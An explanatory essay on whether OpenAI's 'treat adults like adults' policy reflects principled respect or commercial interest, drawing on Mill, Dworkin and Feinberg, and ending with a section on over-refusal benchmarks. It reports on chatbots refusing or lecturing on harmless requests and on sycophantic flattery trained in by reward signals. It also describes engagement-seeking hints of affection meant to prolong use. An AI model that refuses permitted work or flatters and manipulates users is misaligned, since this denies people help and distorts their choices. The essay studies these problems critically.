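# Whether "treat adults like adults" in AI policy is principled respect or commercial convenience

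## What "treat adults like adults" means and how the dispute began

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, invokes the principle "treat adult users like adults" when it lets adults have conversations that it would deny to teenagers. Critics doubt that the principle explains the company's choices, since permissive rules may also bring in users and money. Other people, many of them paying customers, complain that ChatGPT still refuses requests and lectures them.

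The phrase reached a wide public on 14 October 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, he wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He claimed that the company had now mitigated the serious problems and could relax most of the restrictions. He also promised a version of ChatGPT that could write in a very human-like way or act like a friend, but "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing", as quoted in PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025).

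Public reaction focused on the erotica, and the next day Altman posted a longer defence, much of which appears in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post*. He wrote that the erotica was "just one example" of more freedom for adults and that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the policy to the age limits on R-rated films. He said OpenAI would put safety ahead of freedom for teenagers, still not allow things that harm others, and treat users in a mental health crisis differently from everyone else. The Daily Beast pointed out that he did not define harm to others or explain how the company would recognise a user in crisis.

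In that second post, Altman wanted people to be free to use AI "in the ways that they want", and he also wanted, "without being paternalistic", to help them achieve their long-term goals. These aims are often compatible, but they conflict for a man who wants to talk to a chatbot until three in the morning and also wants to keep his job. Giving him what he asks for is deference. Autonomy, a more demanding idea, is a person's capacity to run their own life by values and choices they would endorse on reflection. Cutting him off at midnight for his own good, without his consent, would be paternalism. The slogan rules out the midnight cut-off, but it leaves open whether the company should do anything about the gap between what he asks for and what he would endorse.

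### Where the phrase came from

Altman used the phrase before the erotica plan, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023), in an episode of 25 March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. He complained of a "visceral response to being scolded by a computer". When Fridman added that the system should not treat people like children, Altman replied that treating users like adults "is a thing I say very frequently inside the office", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. Fridman's example was someone who wants to explore the idea that the Earth is flat. In this exchange the phrase was about tone and access to ideas, not sex or the user's age.

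That history is weak evidence that the principle is sincere. It predates the erotica plan by two and a half years, but OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT subscriptions at the time, and not scolding customers is also ordinary good business.

The idea entered OpenAI's written rules in February 2025 with a new edition of the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it aims "to maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible, and that it prefers to make as many instructions as possible easy to override, to "avoid being paternalistic". In a companion announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI added that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model is not causing significant harm.

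Press accounts made the change sound larger than it was. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that the new guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. The Spec did contain such an exception, for creative and scientific contexts among others. But one of its worked examples is a plain request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and OpenAI classed an explicit answer to that request as a violation. The model could write a non-explicit version or decline. OpenAI noted that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and said it was exploring one.

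The phrase appeared in an OpenAI statement on 16 September 2025, a few weeks after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. In the statement, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) named three principles, conceded that they conflict, and placed the phrase under freedom. He said the company used "Treat our adult users like adults" internally, and explained it as "extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". He gave two examples of requests that the model should grant to adults but not to teenagers. The model should not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. It should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a short story that depicts a suicide.

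Between 2023 and 2025, "our users" became "our adult users", which meant OpenAI had to tell adults from minors. Altman announced software that would estimate a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, with the under-18 experience as the default in case of doubt. In some cases or countries, the company might also ask for an identity document before treating someone as an adult, which he admitted was a privacy compromise for adults.

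The dispute has since shifted in response to events involving sexual content, flattery, teenagers and the choice of model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI publishes a looser Model Spec and reports that it is exploring a "grown-up mode" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users |
| August 2025 | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restores the older model after users protest |
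| October 2025 | Altman announces "erotica for verified adults" |
| March 2026 | OpenAI puts the planned adult mode on indefinite hold |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 |
| October 2026 | The attorneys general of eight US states sue OpenAI |

### Principle, cover or broken promise

OpenAI is the chief defender of the view that the principle is sincere, and it argues this most fully in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument is about who is entitled to decide, so it does not depend on users choosing well. It is a good argument against a chatbot that moralises, but a much weaker defence of any particular feature, because the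 company still decides what to build and what to switch on by default.

OpenAI also points to a public commitment to optimise the model's responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone has to judge which time is beneficial, and the commitment covers only the model's responses, not decisions such as whether to launch an adult mode. Outsiders have still welcomed the looser rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz was somewhat concerned about one of the February 2025 changes but called the rest "clearly positive".

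Critics argue, with varying force, that the phrase is cover for pursuing engagement (how much and how often people use a product) and the revenue that follows. Becher (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*, judged the erotica plan "likely also a play for engagement", which leaves room for a sincere motive. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that OpenAI had seen a strong signal of demand. She thought it might be trying to keep its market share while drawing users away from companion chatbots such as Replika. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, is far harsher. He takes the teenage version of ChatGPT as an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot is harmful, knows how to make it less so, and leaves adults with the harmful version because the harm is profitable.

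The teenage version shows that OpenAI can switch these features off, but not why it leaves them on for adults. A company that sincerely believed in treating adults like adults would also build both versions. Altman's own condition, "only if you want it", is a better test. Elgan reports, for instance, that OpenAI bars the teenage version from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Respect for adults' choices can explain allowing such suggestions when an adult asks for a romantic role-play, but not when the chatbot hints at affection to an adult who came for help with a spreadsheet.

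Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Altman himself. In August 2025 he told the video journalist Cleo Abram that OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but would be misaligned with its long-term goal. He was proud that it had not added a "sex bot avatar", but conceded that "sometimes we do get tempted". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, set these remarks beside the erotica announcement two months later. Written erotica on request is very different from an avatar built to seduce, but Altman plainly knew that sexual features could be good for growth.

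The charge has since reached the courts. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that win users' trust, and that the chatbot can then reinforce dangerous beliefs, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Among other remedies, they seek the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused the company of a reckless pursuit of profit. No court has yet upheld these allegations.

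Commercial interest does not always favour permissiveness, though. The investor Mark Cuban objected to the erotica plan partly because he expected parents to keep their children off ChatGPT, which would hurt OpenAI's business. One of the three goals in OpenAI's February 2025 document is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm, which gives it a reason to refuse some requests. Strict rules therefore warrant as much suspicion of a business motive as lenient ones.

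The third group thinks that the models are still too restrictive and that OpenAI does not live up to its phrase. They complain of over-refusal, which means that a model declines an acceptable request or hedges so much that its answer is useless. One user made this complaint in a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The user had asked ChatGPT about the December rollout, and it replied that it would never allow explicit content again, whatever Altman had posted. A chatbot's answers are poor evidence of its maker's plans, but the user had a fair point that nobody could tell what OpenAI now counted as erotica. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* that some adults also complained that the age software had classified them as teenagers.

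The #keep4o campaigners are also part of this dispute. Almost six thousand of them signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, and after OpenAI restored it, they told Nolan they feared the company was routing them to GPT-5 "without consent or notification". They don't fit neatly into either of the other camps. Their protest is good evidence that adults want what OpenAI says they want, but some of them were mourning a friendship or romance with a chatbot, which is exactly the kind of attachment that worries people concerned about engagement.

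### How a company sets a chatbot's behaviour

These camps often argue about different parts of the same product. OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behavior at several points, and at each one it can choose whether to defer to users.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks every instruction by authority. The company's platform rules override instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions override users'. Guidelines rank below all of these, and a user can override them without saying so. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. The February 2025 rule on erotica was a platform rule, so no user's request could change it. In this part of the system, treating adults like adults means moving a rule far enough down the ranking that an adult user can override it.

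A written rule affects a model's behavior only through training. A language model first learns to continue text from a huge body of writing. Its developer then trains it further on conversations, using a reward signal, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score tracks what people like to read, the model can become sycophantic, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman told Fridman in 2023 that people mostly want a model trained on human feedback to the worldview they already hold. A company that fully satisfied that wish could leave its users worse informed than before.

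Training also explains how a model can refuse requests that the policy allows. OpenAI writes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec or teach something that contradicts it. A user who is refused can't easily tell whether the company forbids the request or the model has learned the rules badly.

Filters and enforcement outside the model can block a request or suspend an account regardless of how the model would have answered. An attempt to get sexual material involving children out of ChatGPT now triggers a warning and a 24-hour suspension, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. No party to this dispute wants that rule changed. Other filters are more open to dispute, because a filter tuned to catch nearly everything harmful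 will also block some adults' legitimate requests.

The product settings come last: the default personality, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, the age estimate attached to an account, the features reserved for subscribers, and the choice of which model answers. The #keep4o users objected to OpenAI changing the model that answered them, not to a written rule. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model and not the entire product.

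## What respecting an adult's choices requires

Most of the argument over whether anyone may interfere with an adult for her own good starts from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use its power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to other people, which philosophers call the harm principle. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," he wrote. Mill limited the principle to people of mature faculties, so it does not cover children.

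Mill's principle restricts compulsion, whether by law or by the pressure of public opinion, but leaves people free to argue, warn and plead. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, he denied that his doctrine was one of "selfish indifference". People may press unwanted advice on a man as long as he remains the final judge, and Mill wished that good manners did less to stop them from pointing out each other's faults. A chatbot can therefore lecture its users without breaking Mill's rule, though they may find it tiresome.

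A chatbot that declines to write something doesn't compel anyone, so OpenAI cannot derive a duty to produce whatever an adult requests from Mill. His worry about social pressure is more useful to the company. He thought such pressure could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape". If a few companies supplied much of the world's writing and advice, and all refused the same subjects, their refusals would start to resemble that pressure.

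In *Paternalism* (1972), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments mixed together in Mill. The first is that a person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. Dworkin objects that this depends on the facts and so supports only a presumption against interfering. He quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who complained that Mill imagined everyone as a middle-aged man with settled desires, "not liable to be artificially stimulated by external influences". A chatbot trained on what people like to read is such an influence, so this argument is weaker for chatbots than for most things an adult buys.

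Mill's other argument is that choosing for oneself is part of being a person and has value even when the choice is bad, so evidence that people make foolish decisions does not refute it. But Dworkin thinks this argument itself allows a little paternalism, since Mill would have voided a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery and so gives up his freedom to make any further choices.

Dworkin's later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, is stricter than the everyday idea of interfering with someone for his own good without his consent, because his good must be the only reason for interfering. Under this definition, a company that refuses to write erotica because it fears lawsuits or bad press is protecting itself rather than being paternalistic, although the user gets the same refusal. Dropping such a rule may be sensible, but it isn't much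 of a concession to anyone's autonomy.

In *Legal Paternalism*, Joel Feinberg compared a state that protects people from themselves to a parent who thinks that "daddy knows best". *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes his conclusion that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. This is soft paternalism. A hard paternalist would sometimes override a choice that he knew to be informed and voluntary.

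The usual example is Mill's man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, a soft paternalist would let him, while a hard paternalist may still stop him. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of lecture notes on Feinberg, lists what can make a choice nonvoluntary: misinformation, neurosis, clouded judgment, or a risk so unreasonable that one can presume something has gone wrong. The notes say the aim is not to judge whether the choice is wise, but the last item lets an unwise choice count as evidence that it was not voluntary.

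Harry Frankfurt's account fits chatbots best, although he was interested in free will rather than the limits of the state. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) observed that people have desires about their desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When she takes the drug she does what she wants, but her will is not the will she wants, as a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt's later papers put more weight on which desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly, since she can also have conflicting desires about her desires.

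A system that keeps someone company every night may change what she endorses as well as what she craves, a difficulty absent from Frankfurt's example of the addict. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, cites researchers who argue that maximising engagement gives AI systems an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If the company behind the system created her approval on reflection, that approval is not good evidence of her autonomy.

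### Leaving people alone, pleasing them and helping them choose

The slogan "treat adults like adults" conflates three ways of treating a person. A public library mostly leaves its readers alone. A casino host who brings a gambler another drink gives him what he wants at that moment. A running coach who gets a client out of bed at six, because he asked her to, supports a choice he made on reflection, even though he regrets it at the time.

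Chatbot developers tend to equate respecting users' choices with accommodating them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that current assistants reduce autonomy to deference and treat a user's choice as an order to carry out. They contrast this with "supported agency", in which the user stays in control while the assistant can challenge her, ask for her reasons or bring up trade-offs.

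A company can't fully follow the library's approach, because it has to design something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point with a school cafeteria, where some food has to be at eye level and pupils will take more of it. OpenAI likewise has to choose the chatbot's default personality, its default answer length and how it responds when a user says goodnight. Each choice will make some behaviour more likely, whether or not anyone intended it.

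A company can undermine a person's autonomy without removing any of her options. Suppose a companion chatbot responds to every goodnight by hinting that it will be lonely. The user can still close the app with one tap. According to the encyclopedia entry, an influence limits someone's autonomy if she would reject it once she knew of it, and if it would then stop working on her. A user who learned that a product team added the hint to lengthen sessions would probably reject it and no longer be swayed by it, so by this criterion it limits her autonomy. A warning label on a cigarette packet does not, because it works by informing people.

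The criterion is better than the word "manipulation" alone, which the entry calls amorphous. The entry reports experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left supported nudges (ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options) when the example served a liberal agenda and opposed them when it served a conservative one. People on the right did the reverse. Anyone who calls a chatbot feature manipulative should therefore be able to name the feature and explain why users would object if they understood it.

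### Three requests from one adult

Suppose Ruth, who is 41 and of sound mind, asks an AI assistant for three things. She wants an explicit story about two fictional adults. She wants praise for her plan to open a notebook shop, which assumes that one in five passers-by will buy something. She also wants the assistant to refuse to chat with her after midnight.

On Mill's account, nobody may stop Ruth from getting her story, because it harms no one else. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, reluctantly adds that the law may sometimes restrict what offends almost everybody, but his motivating example is an obscene billboard in Times Square. Only Ruth sees the story in her private chat, and she asked for it. The remaining objection is that erotica is bad for her character. The encyclopedia entry calls interference on such grounds moral paternalism, and Mill's principle rules it out.

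To leave Ruth alone, OpenAI only has to avoid stopping her from getting a story elsewhere. Pleasing her means writing it. Supporting her reflective choice also means writing it, unless she has told the assistant that she is trying to give up such stories, because a company shouldn't act on regrets she has never expressed. Pleasing her and supporting her reflective choice differ in what the assistant does after the story. If it adds an unrequested hint that the heroine has another secret, so that Ruth keeps reading, it is encouraging a want she didn't have when she asked.

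The accounts of respect lead to different responses to Ruth's notebook shop. Leaving her alone means not stopping her from opening it, pleasing her means telling her the plan is brilliant, and supporting her choice means telling her that one in five is a wildly optimistic figure.

One of the smokers Dworkin discusses doesn't know that cigarettes shorten lives. He needs information, and Dworkin doesn't consider giving it to him an interference with his liberty. Ruth is in the same position. Feinberg's account gives a stronger reason to be honest with her, because misinformation makes a choice less voluntary. If the assistant's praise persuades Ruth to spend her savings, others have less reason to respect her decision. Flattery therefore can't be defended as respect for adults, because it reduces the voluntariness that makes their choices worth respecting.

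Ruth may already know about the one-in-five problem and just want encouragement before she meets her bank, in which case praise doesn't deceive her. The assistant can ask whether she wants encouragement or an assessment, or mention the figure once and then encourage her, but the decision to open the shop is hers.

Anderson and colleagues would let the user settle this in advance by choosing whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. The coach may disagree with the user but has to give reasons, and the user can overrule it. Mill could not object to a coach that people choose for themselves, but someone who loves flattery won't choose one. Mill described the general problem in another work, in a passage Dworkin quotes: "Those who most need to be made wiser and better, usually desire it least."

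In her last request, on a Sunday afternoon, Ruth asks the assistant to refuse to chat after midnight, even if she begs. At one o'clock on Tuesday morning, she begs it to chat.

Dworkin considers nearly the same case, in which a man who knows that he breaks his resolutions asks a friend to refuse his later requests, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Ruth consented to being refused, so refusing her is not paternalism on Dworkin's definition. In Frankfurt's terms, she is a minor version of the unwilling addict, and an assistant that gives in sides with the desire she wanted help resisting. Only the policy of pleasing her now clearly favours giving in. A rule of non-interference gives no definite answer, because the assistant overrides something Ruth said whether it gives in or refuses.

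Mill distrusted decisions that bind a person's future self even after experience has shown them to be mistaken, so the company should let Ruth cancel the midnight rule, but not at one in the morning. Making the cancellation take effect at noon would protect her resolution without holding her to it for life. The rule also should not stop her from asking whether her daughter's fever is dangerous.

If Ruth had never asked for the rule, the company should not impose it, and this is where OpenAI's slogan is most clearly right. Perhaps she chats until three, knows that it makes her tired at work, and doesn't much care. She resembles another of Dworkin's smokers, who knows the facts but discounts them because the danger is far off. Dworkin would let the state interfere with people like him only if the harm is severe, the authorities carry a heavy burden of proof, and no less restrictive measure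 would work. Lost sleep falls far short of that standard. The assistant can mention the time and offer her the midnight rule, but it should drop the matter if she isn't interested.

The explicit story and the praise may well bring Ruth back for more, so a company could grant them out of respect or out of greed. Greed is a much poorer explanation for turning her away on Tuesday under the midnight rule, since that sends her to bed.

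### What a commercial motive proves

OpenAI's interest in engagement doesn't settle whether its policy is justified, though critics who point to it sometimes write as if it did. A rule can have a good justification that played no part in its adoption. Dworkin's example is the law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. Legislators may have passed it purely to protect riders from themselves, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld it on the ground that injured riders might become a burden on the public. Dworkin thought the court's reasoning dubious, but it was still a different reason for the same law. Similarly, OpenAI might allow erotica purely to sell subscriptions and still be right that adults are entitled to read it.

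In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses people who profit from other people's vices. He thought society must tolerate gambling, but asked whether it must also tolerate the keeper of a gambling house. One argument is that if an act is permissible, making a living from it can't make it a crime. The opposing argument is that the state may reasonably shield people from "instigators who cannot possibly be impartial", so that they choose for themselves, wisely or foolishly. Mill saw considerable force in the second argument but declined to decide the question.

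Mill was firmer about ordinary trade. He called drink sellers' financial interest in drunkenness "a real evil" and thought it justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise be wrong, though not a ban, since people need the sellers for legitimate purposes. He also held that a ban on a product wrongs the buyer, not the seller. So when a company appeals to the freedom of adults, that freedom belongs to buyers like Ruth. It gives OpenAI no right to sell to her however it likes, and a rule about how the company sells need not insult her.

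A company's motive matters when we are deciding whether to believe it. A company that sincerely respects adults will probably say so, but so will one that merely finds permissiveness profitable. Suppose a sincere company would adopt the slogan "treat adults like adults" nine times in ten and an opportunistic one eight times in ten. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should be only 53 per cent confident of sincerity after hearing it. Now suppose the company instead does something costly, which a sincere company would do half the time and an opportunistic one only one time in ten. The same person's confidence should rise from 50 to 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the slogan is weak evidence of sincerity and a costly action is stronger evidence.

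Lange goes further, arguing that people cannot rely on conflicted judgment even when it produces a good result. A trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she profits from does wrong even if the venture succeeds. Whether AI developers owe their users a trustee's loyalty (a fiduciary duty) is open to dispute, and Lange does not think that the duty would forbid them to profit. The problem of evidence remains even if they owe no such duty. Ruth cannot see how OpenAI trained the assistant or why it chose a particular default, so she has little to go on except the word of a company with an interest in what she believes.

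Defenders of the company can reasonably reply that profit and respect usually coincide in a competitive market. Mill believed that free sellers would provide good products cheaply, "under the sole check of equal freedom to the buyers for supplying themselves elsewhere". If a chatbot patronises Ruth, she will switch to one that doesn't. This seems right for much of what people do with chatbots. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula soon finds out whether it works, so the company that serves her best will tend to earn the most.

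The reply fails when Ruth can't tell that the assistant is serving her badly. Praise for a bad plan feels like good advice until her shop closes, and even then she may blame the location. Lange observes that each answer can look helpful by itself while the effect builds up over months. The reply also fails when leaving is painful, because the assistant remembers two years of her life or because she has grown fond of it. And it fails when she keeps coming back for reasons she wouldn't endorse. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. Competition can make this worse, since she may switch to a rival that flatters her more.

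By this reasoning, written erotica on request is one of the safer products to leave to the market. Ruth knows whether she liked the story, but it's much harder for her to tell whether the assistant was honest about her shop. Critics who worry about commercial motives should therefore be more concerned about the assistant's praise than about the erotica it writes.

### Four tests

Four tests of a company's conduct follow from this argument, though none of the writers above proposed them as a set. The tests can show how much weight OpenAI gives the principle when it conflicts with other considerations. They can't reveal what the company "really" believes, because it employs many people with different motives.

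| Test | Sincere respect predicts | Convenience predicts | Mixed motives predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company keep to the principle when it costs money? | It accepts some real losses | It drops the principle or redefines it | It accepts small losses and gives way before large ones |
| Does it honour choices that reduce use? | Users can set limits as easily as any other preference, and the limits hold | Limits are absent, hidden or easy to talk the assistant out of | Limits exist, but few users find them |
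| Does it tell users what bears on their choice? | It volunteers facts that make the product look worse | It discloses what the law demands or what helps sales | It gives general warnings and keeps its own measurements private |
| Does it apply the principle alike to profitable and unprofitable subjects? | Subjects with similar risks get similar rules | Freedom follows revenue | Rules are even until a subject brings lawsuits or bad press |

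The idea of judging people's sincerity by what they will give up for a principle is old. Feinberg quotes the English judge Patrick Devlin, who wrote of moral reformers that "a willingness to suffer is the most convincing proof of sincerity." Mill knew of a similar argument about religious innovators and, Feinberg reports, thought persecution a wasteful and ungenerous way to test an idea. Likewise, nobody should want a company to lose money just to make a point, but when its principle and its profits conflict, its choice is evidence of how sincerely it holds the principle.

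Whether a company keeps to the principle when it loses money by doing so is not conclusive evidence of its motives. A company may accept a loss this year to build its reputation, and it may retreat from a permissive policy because it has discovered a danger. The loss also has to come from keeping to the principle. Altman said OpenAI had passed up a "sex bot avatar". That counts against the theory that the company will do anything for growth, but it doesn't show devotion to treating adults like adults, since some adults would have liked the avatar.

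Ruth's midnight rule is one example of the test about reduced use. Others are a request for shorter answers with no question at the end, or for help cancelling a subscription. A self-interested company may behave just like a sincere one here if a heavy user on a flat monthly fee costs more to serve than she pays, because it saves money when she logs off. A limit that hardly anyone switches on is also cheap to provide and makes for good publicity. Better evidence of sincerity would be an assistant that keeps to the rule at one in the morning and a company that puts the setting where people like Ruth will see it.

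The disclosure test has the firmest philosophical support. Mill would let the law require a warning label on poison, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. Dworkin similarly thinks it is wrong to call truth-in-advertising laws paternalistic. Ruth would want to know whether the company had rewarded the assistant for answers that people liked, whether it had chosen the default personality because people came back to it more often, and whether a different model was now answering her.

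Explaining a default to users may not make it less effective. The encyclopedia entry cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people learned that it had been chosen because defaults are usually effective. That is only one study, in a setting very unlike a chatbot, but it gives a company less reason to assume that an explanation would spoil the default. A warning may reflect only a company's fear of being sued. Silence is also ambiguous, because the company may not have measured what users would want to know. Lange would not accept that excuse, because he thinks a developer that could detect a pattern of harm and doesn't look is already at fault.

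The last test requires freedoms that adults want but that bring in little money. Examples might be candid information about doses for someone who is going to take a drug anyway, or a bleak short story about suicide. If a company relaxes its rules on erotica but not on these, convenience becomes the more likely explanation. But the subjects are never exactly comparable. A wrong dose can kill someone, so a sincere company may well be stricter about drugs than about erotica. Nor does being equally permissive on every subject prove sincerity, because a company that profits from every conversation has a reason to allow them all. The most informative subjects are therefore the ones that cause the company trouble and attract hardly any customers.

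## The charge that AI models refuse too much

People who think chatbots patronise adults usually point first to refusals. For example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model refuses to help. Someone types "legal insider trading" and the model replies only that insider trading is illegal and unethical, even though company directors may lawfully trade their own firm's shares if they follow the rules. Someone else asks what happens during sexual intercourse, and the model answers that it can't write erotica.

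These exchanges come from the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which gives them as examples of replies that break the company's rules. In other examples the model won't translate "is weed legal here?" into German, won't write a paragraph criticising conversion therapy, and won't roast a balding computer science professor who has asked for a roasting. OpenAI wrote these exchanges as illustrations, so they don't show how often its models fail in this way, though it would have little reason to write rules against such failures if they never happened.

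The complaint is strongest when the user has a good purpose that the model can't detect. Crime novelists need to write convincingly competent criminals. Patients look up drug combinations when they can't reach their doctor, and tenants ask what a landlord may legally do because they can't afford a lawyer. If the model only advises them to consult a professional, they learn nothing new, and some will go ahead anyway.

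Lectures annoy people for a slightly different reason. In another of OpenAI's examples of a violation, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model opens with ethical questions to consider. Dworkin was right that giving an ignorant smoker the facts doesn't interfere with his liberty, but anyone founding a tobacco company has already heard that smoking kills, so the lecture adds only disapproval.

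OpenAI accepts more of this case than its critics tend to notice. It tells its models to refuse only when the rules require it, and never to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intentions. The second instruction is sensible because honest users would resent the question and dishonest ones would lie. OpenAI also worries, much as Mill did about social pressure, that a model that avoids a subject in millions of conversations could keep some opinions out of public debate.

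### How needless refusals arise

Two of OpenAI's examples show why the problem is hard. A model should answer a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre (about 4.19 cubic metres), because mentioning a bomb is no reason to refuse. It should refuse a user who wants help building the bomb and asks for the volume so that he can buy enough explosives. The two requests share most of their words and need the same school formula.

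A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "bomb" gets the first request wrong, and one that answers any geometry question gets the second wrong. Training on dangerous requests can easily teach the first habit, because those requests are full of alarming words, which are easier to learn than the intention behind them. The model that replied about insider trading seems to have made the same mistake, reacting to a familiar phrase and ignoring the word "legal" in front of it.

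(Refusing to calculate the volume hardly hinders the bomber, who can look up the formula. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it. That is a reason about what the company wants to be associated with, and it has nothing to do with the bomber's own good.)

The reward signal can make over-refusal worse. If training only penalises harmful answers, a model can avoid every penalty by refusing everything, so developers have to reward answering as well. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) did this on harmless prompts by averaging a score from a reward model that favours helpful answers with one from GPT-5-mini, a language model that checked whether the reply was a refusal.

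Even a filter that works well can block mostly innocent people when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a million requests touch on a dangerous subject and 1,000 come from people who mean harm. A strict filter that catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the others would stop 990 people who mean harm and 19,980 who don't. About 95 per cent of the people it blocks would be innocent.

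Suppose a looser filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.2 per cent of the rest. It stops 900 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones. Moving from the looser filter to the strict one stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks 17,982 more harmless ones, or about 200 for each. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever harmful requests are rare. Blocking 200 harmless requests is well justified if it stops a biological weapon, but unreasonable if it stops a shoplifter. A company that applies one cautious threshold to every subject will therefore refuse far too much on the minor ones.

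People blame AI companies more for harmful answers than for harmful refusals, which gives the companies a reason to be cautious. If a chatbot's answer contributes to a death, the family may sue, newspapers report it, and executives have to explain themselves. But if a chatbot won't tell a patient which painkillers she can safely combine, she closes the tab and nobody at the company hears about it. The employees who decide when the chatbot should refuse will therefore think more about lawsuits than about patients like her. This is a reason to expect too many refusals whether a company sincerely wants to treat adults like adults or only wants their money.

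### What the tests have found

Researchers measure over-refusal by collecting harmless requests that look harmful and counting how many a model declines. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest, an early test set that pairs safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), with unsafe ones that resemble them. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench, released in 2024, used language models to generate tens of thousands of harmless prompts that look harmful.

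Current models do so well on these tests that the tests have little room left to show improvement. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested each of six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, 5,914 of them from tests of over-refusal. It describes the classic over-refusal sets as "close to saturated". Refusal rates from 2023 are therefore outdated evidence about today's chatbots.

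This is good news for users, with two qualifications. Developers know the classic tests, so models may have learned to handle a question about killing a Python process without learning to handle a novelist's question about killing a character. The researchers also counted refusals by the model separately from blocks by a provider's filter. That is the right way to study a model, but the user gets no answer in either case.

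Over-refusal also remains common in newer kinds of model. *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses requests that only seem harmful to test models that accept speech or other audio. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80 per cent of them and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40 per cent. The researchers trace much of this to models overlooking background information that would have shown the request to be harmless. When they added a written description of the background, the average refusal rate fell in every model. Needless refusal is thus partly a failure of understanding that a company could reduce without accepting more harm.

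Those audio figures come from other companies' models and from prompts that the researchers chose because they are difficult for models, so they can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT. A rate of 48.80 per cent on such a test doesn't mean that a model refuses half of everyday requests, and none of these studies measures how often users meet a needless refusal in ordinary use.

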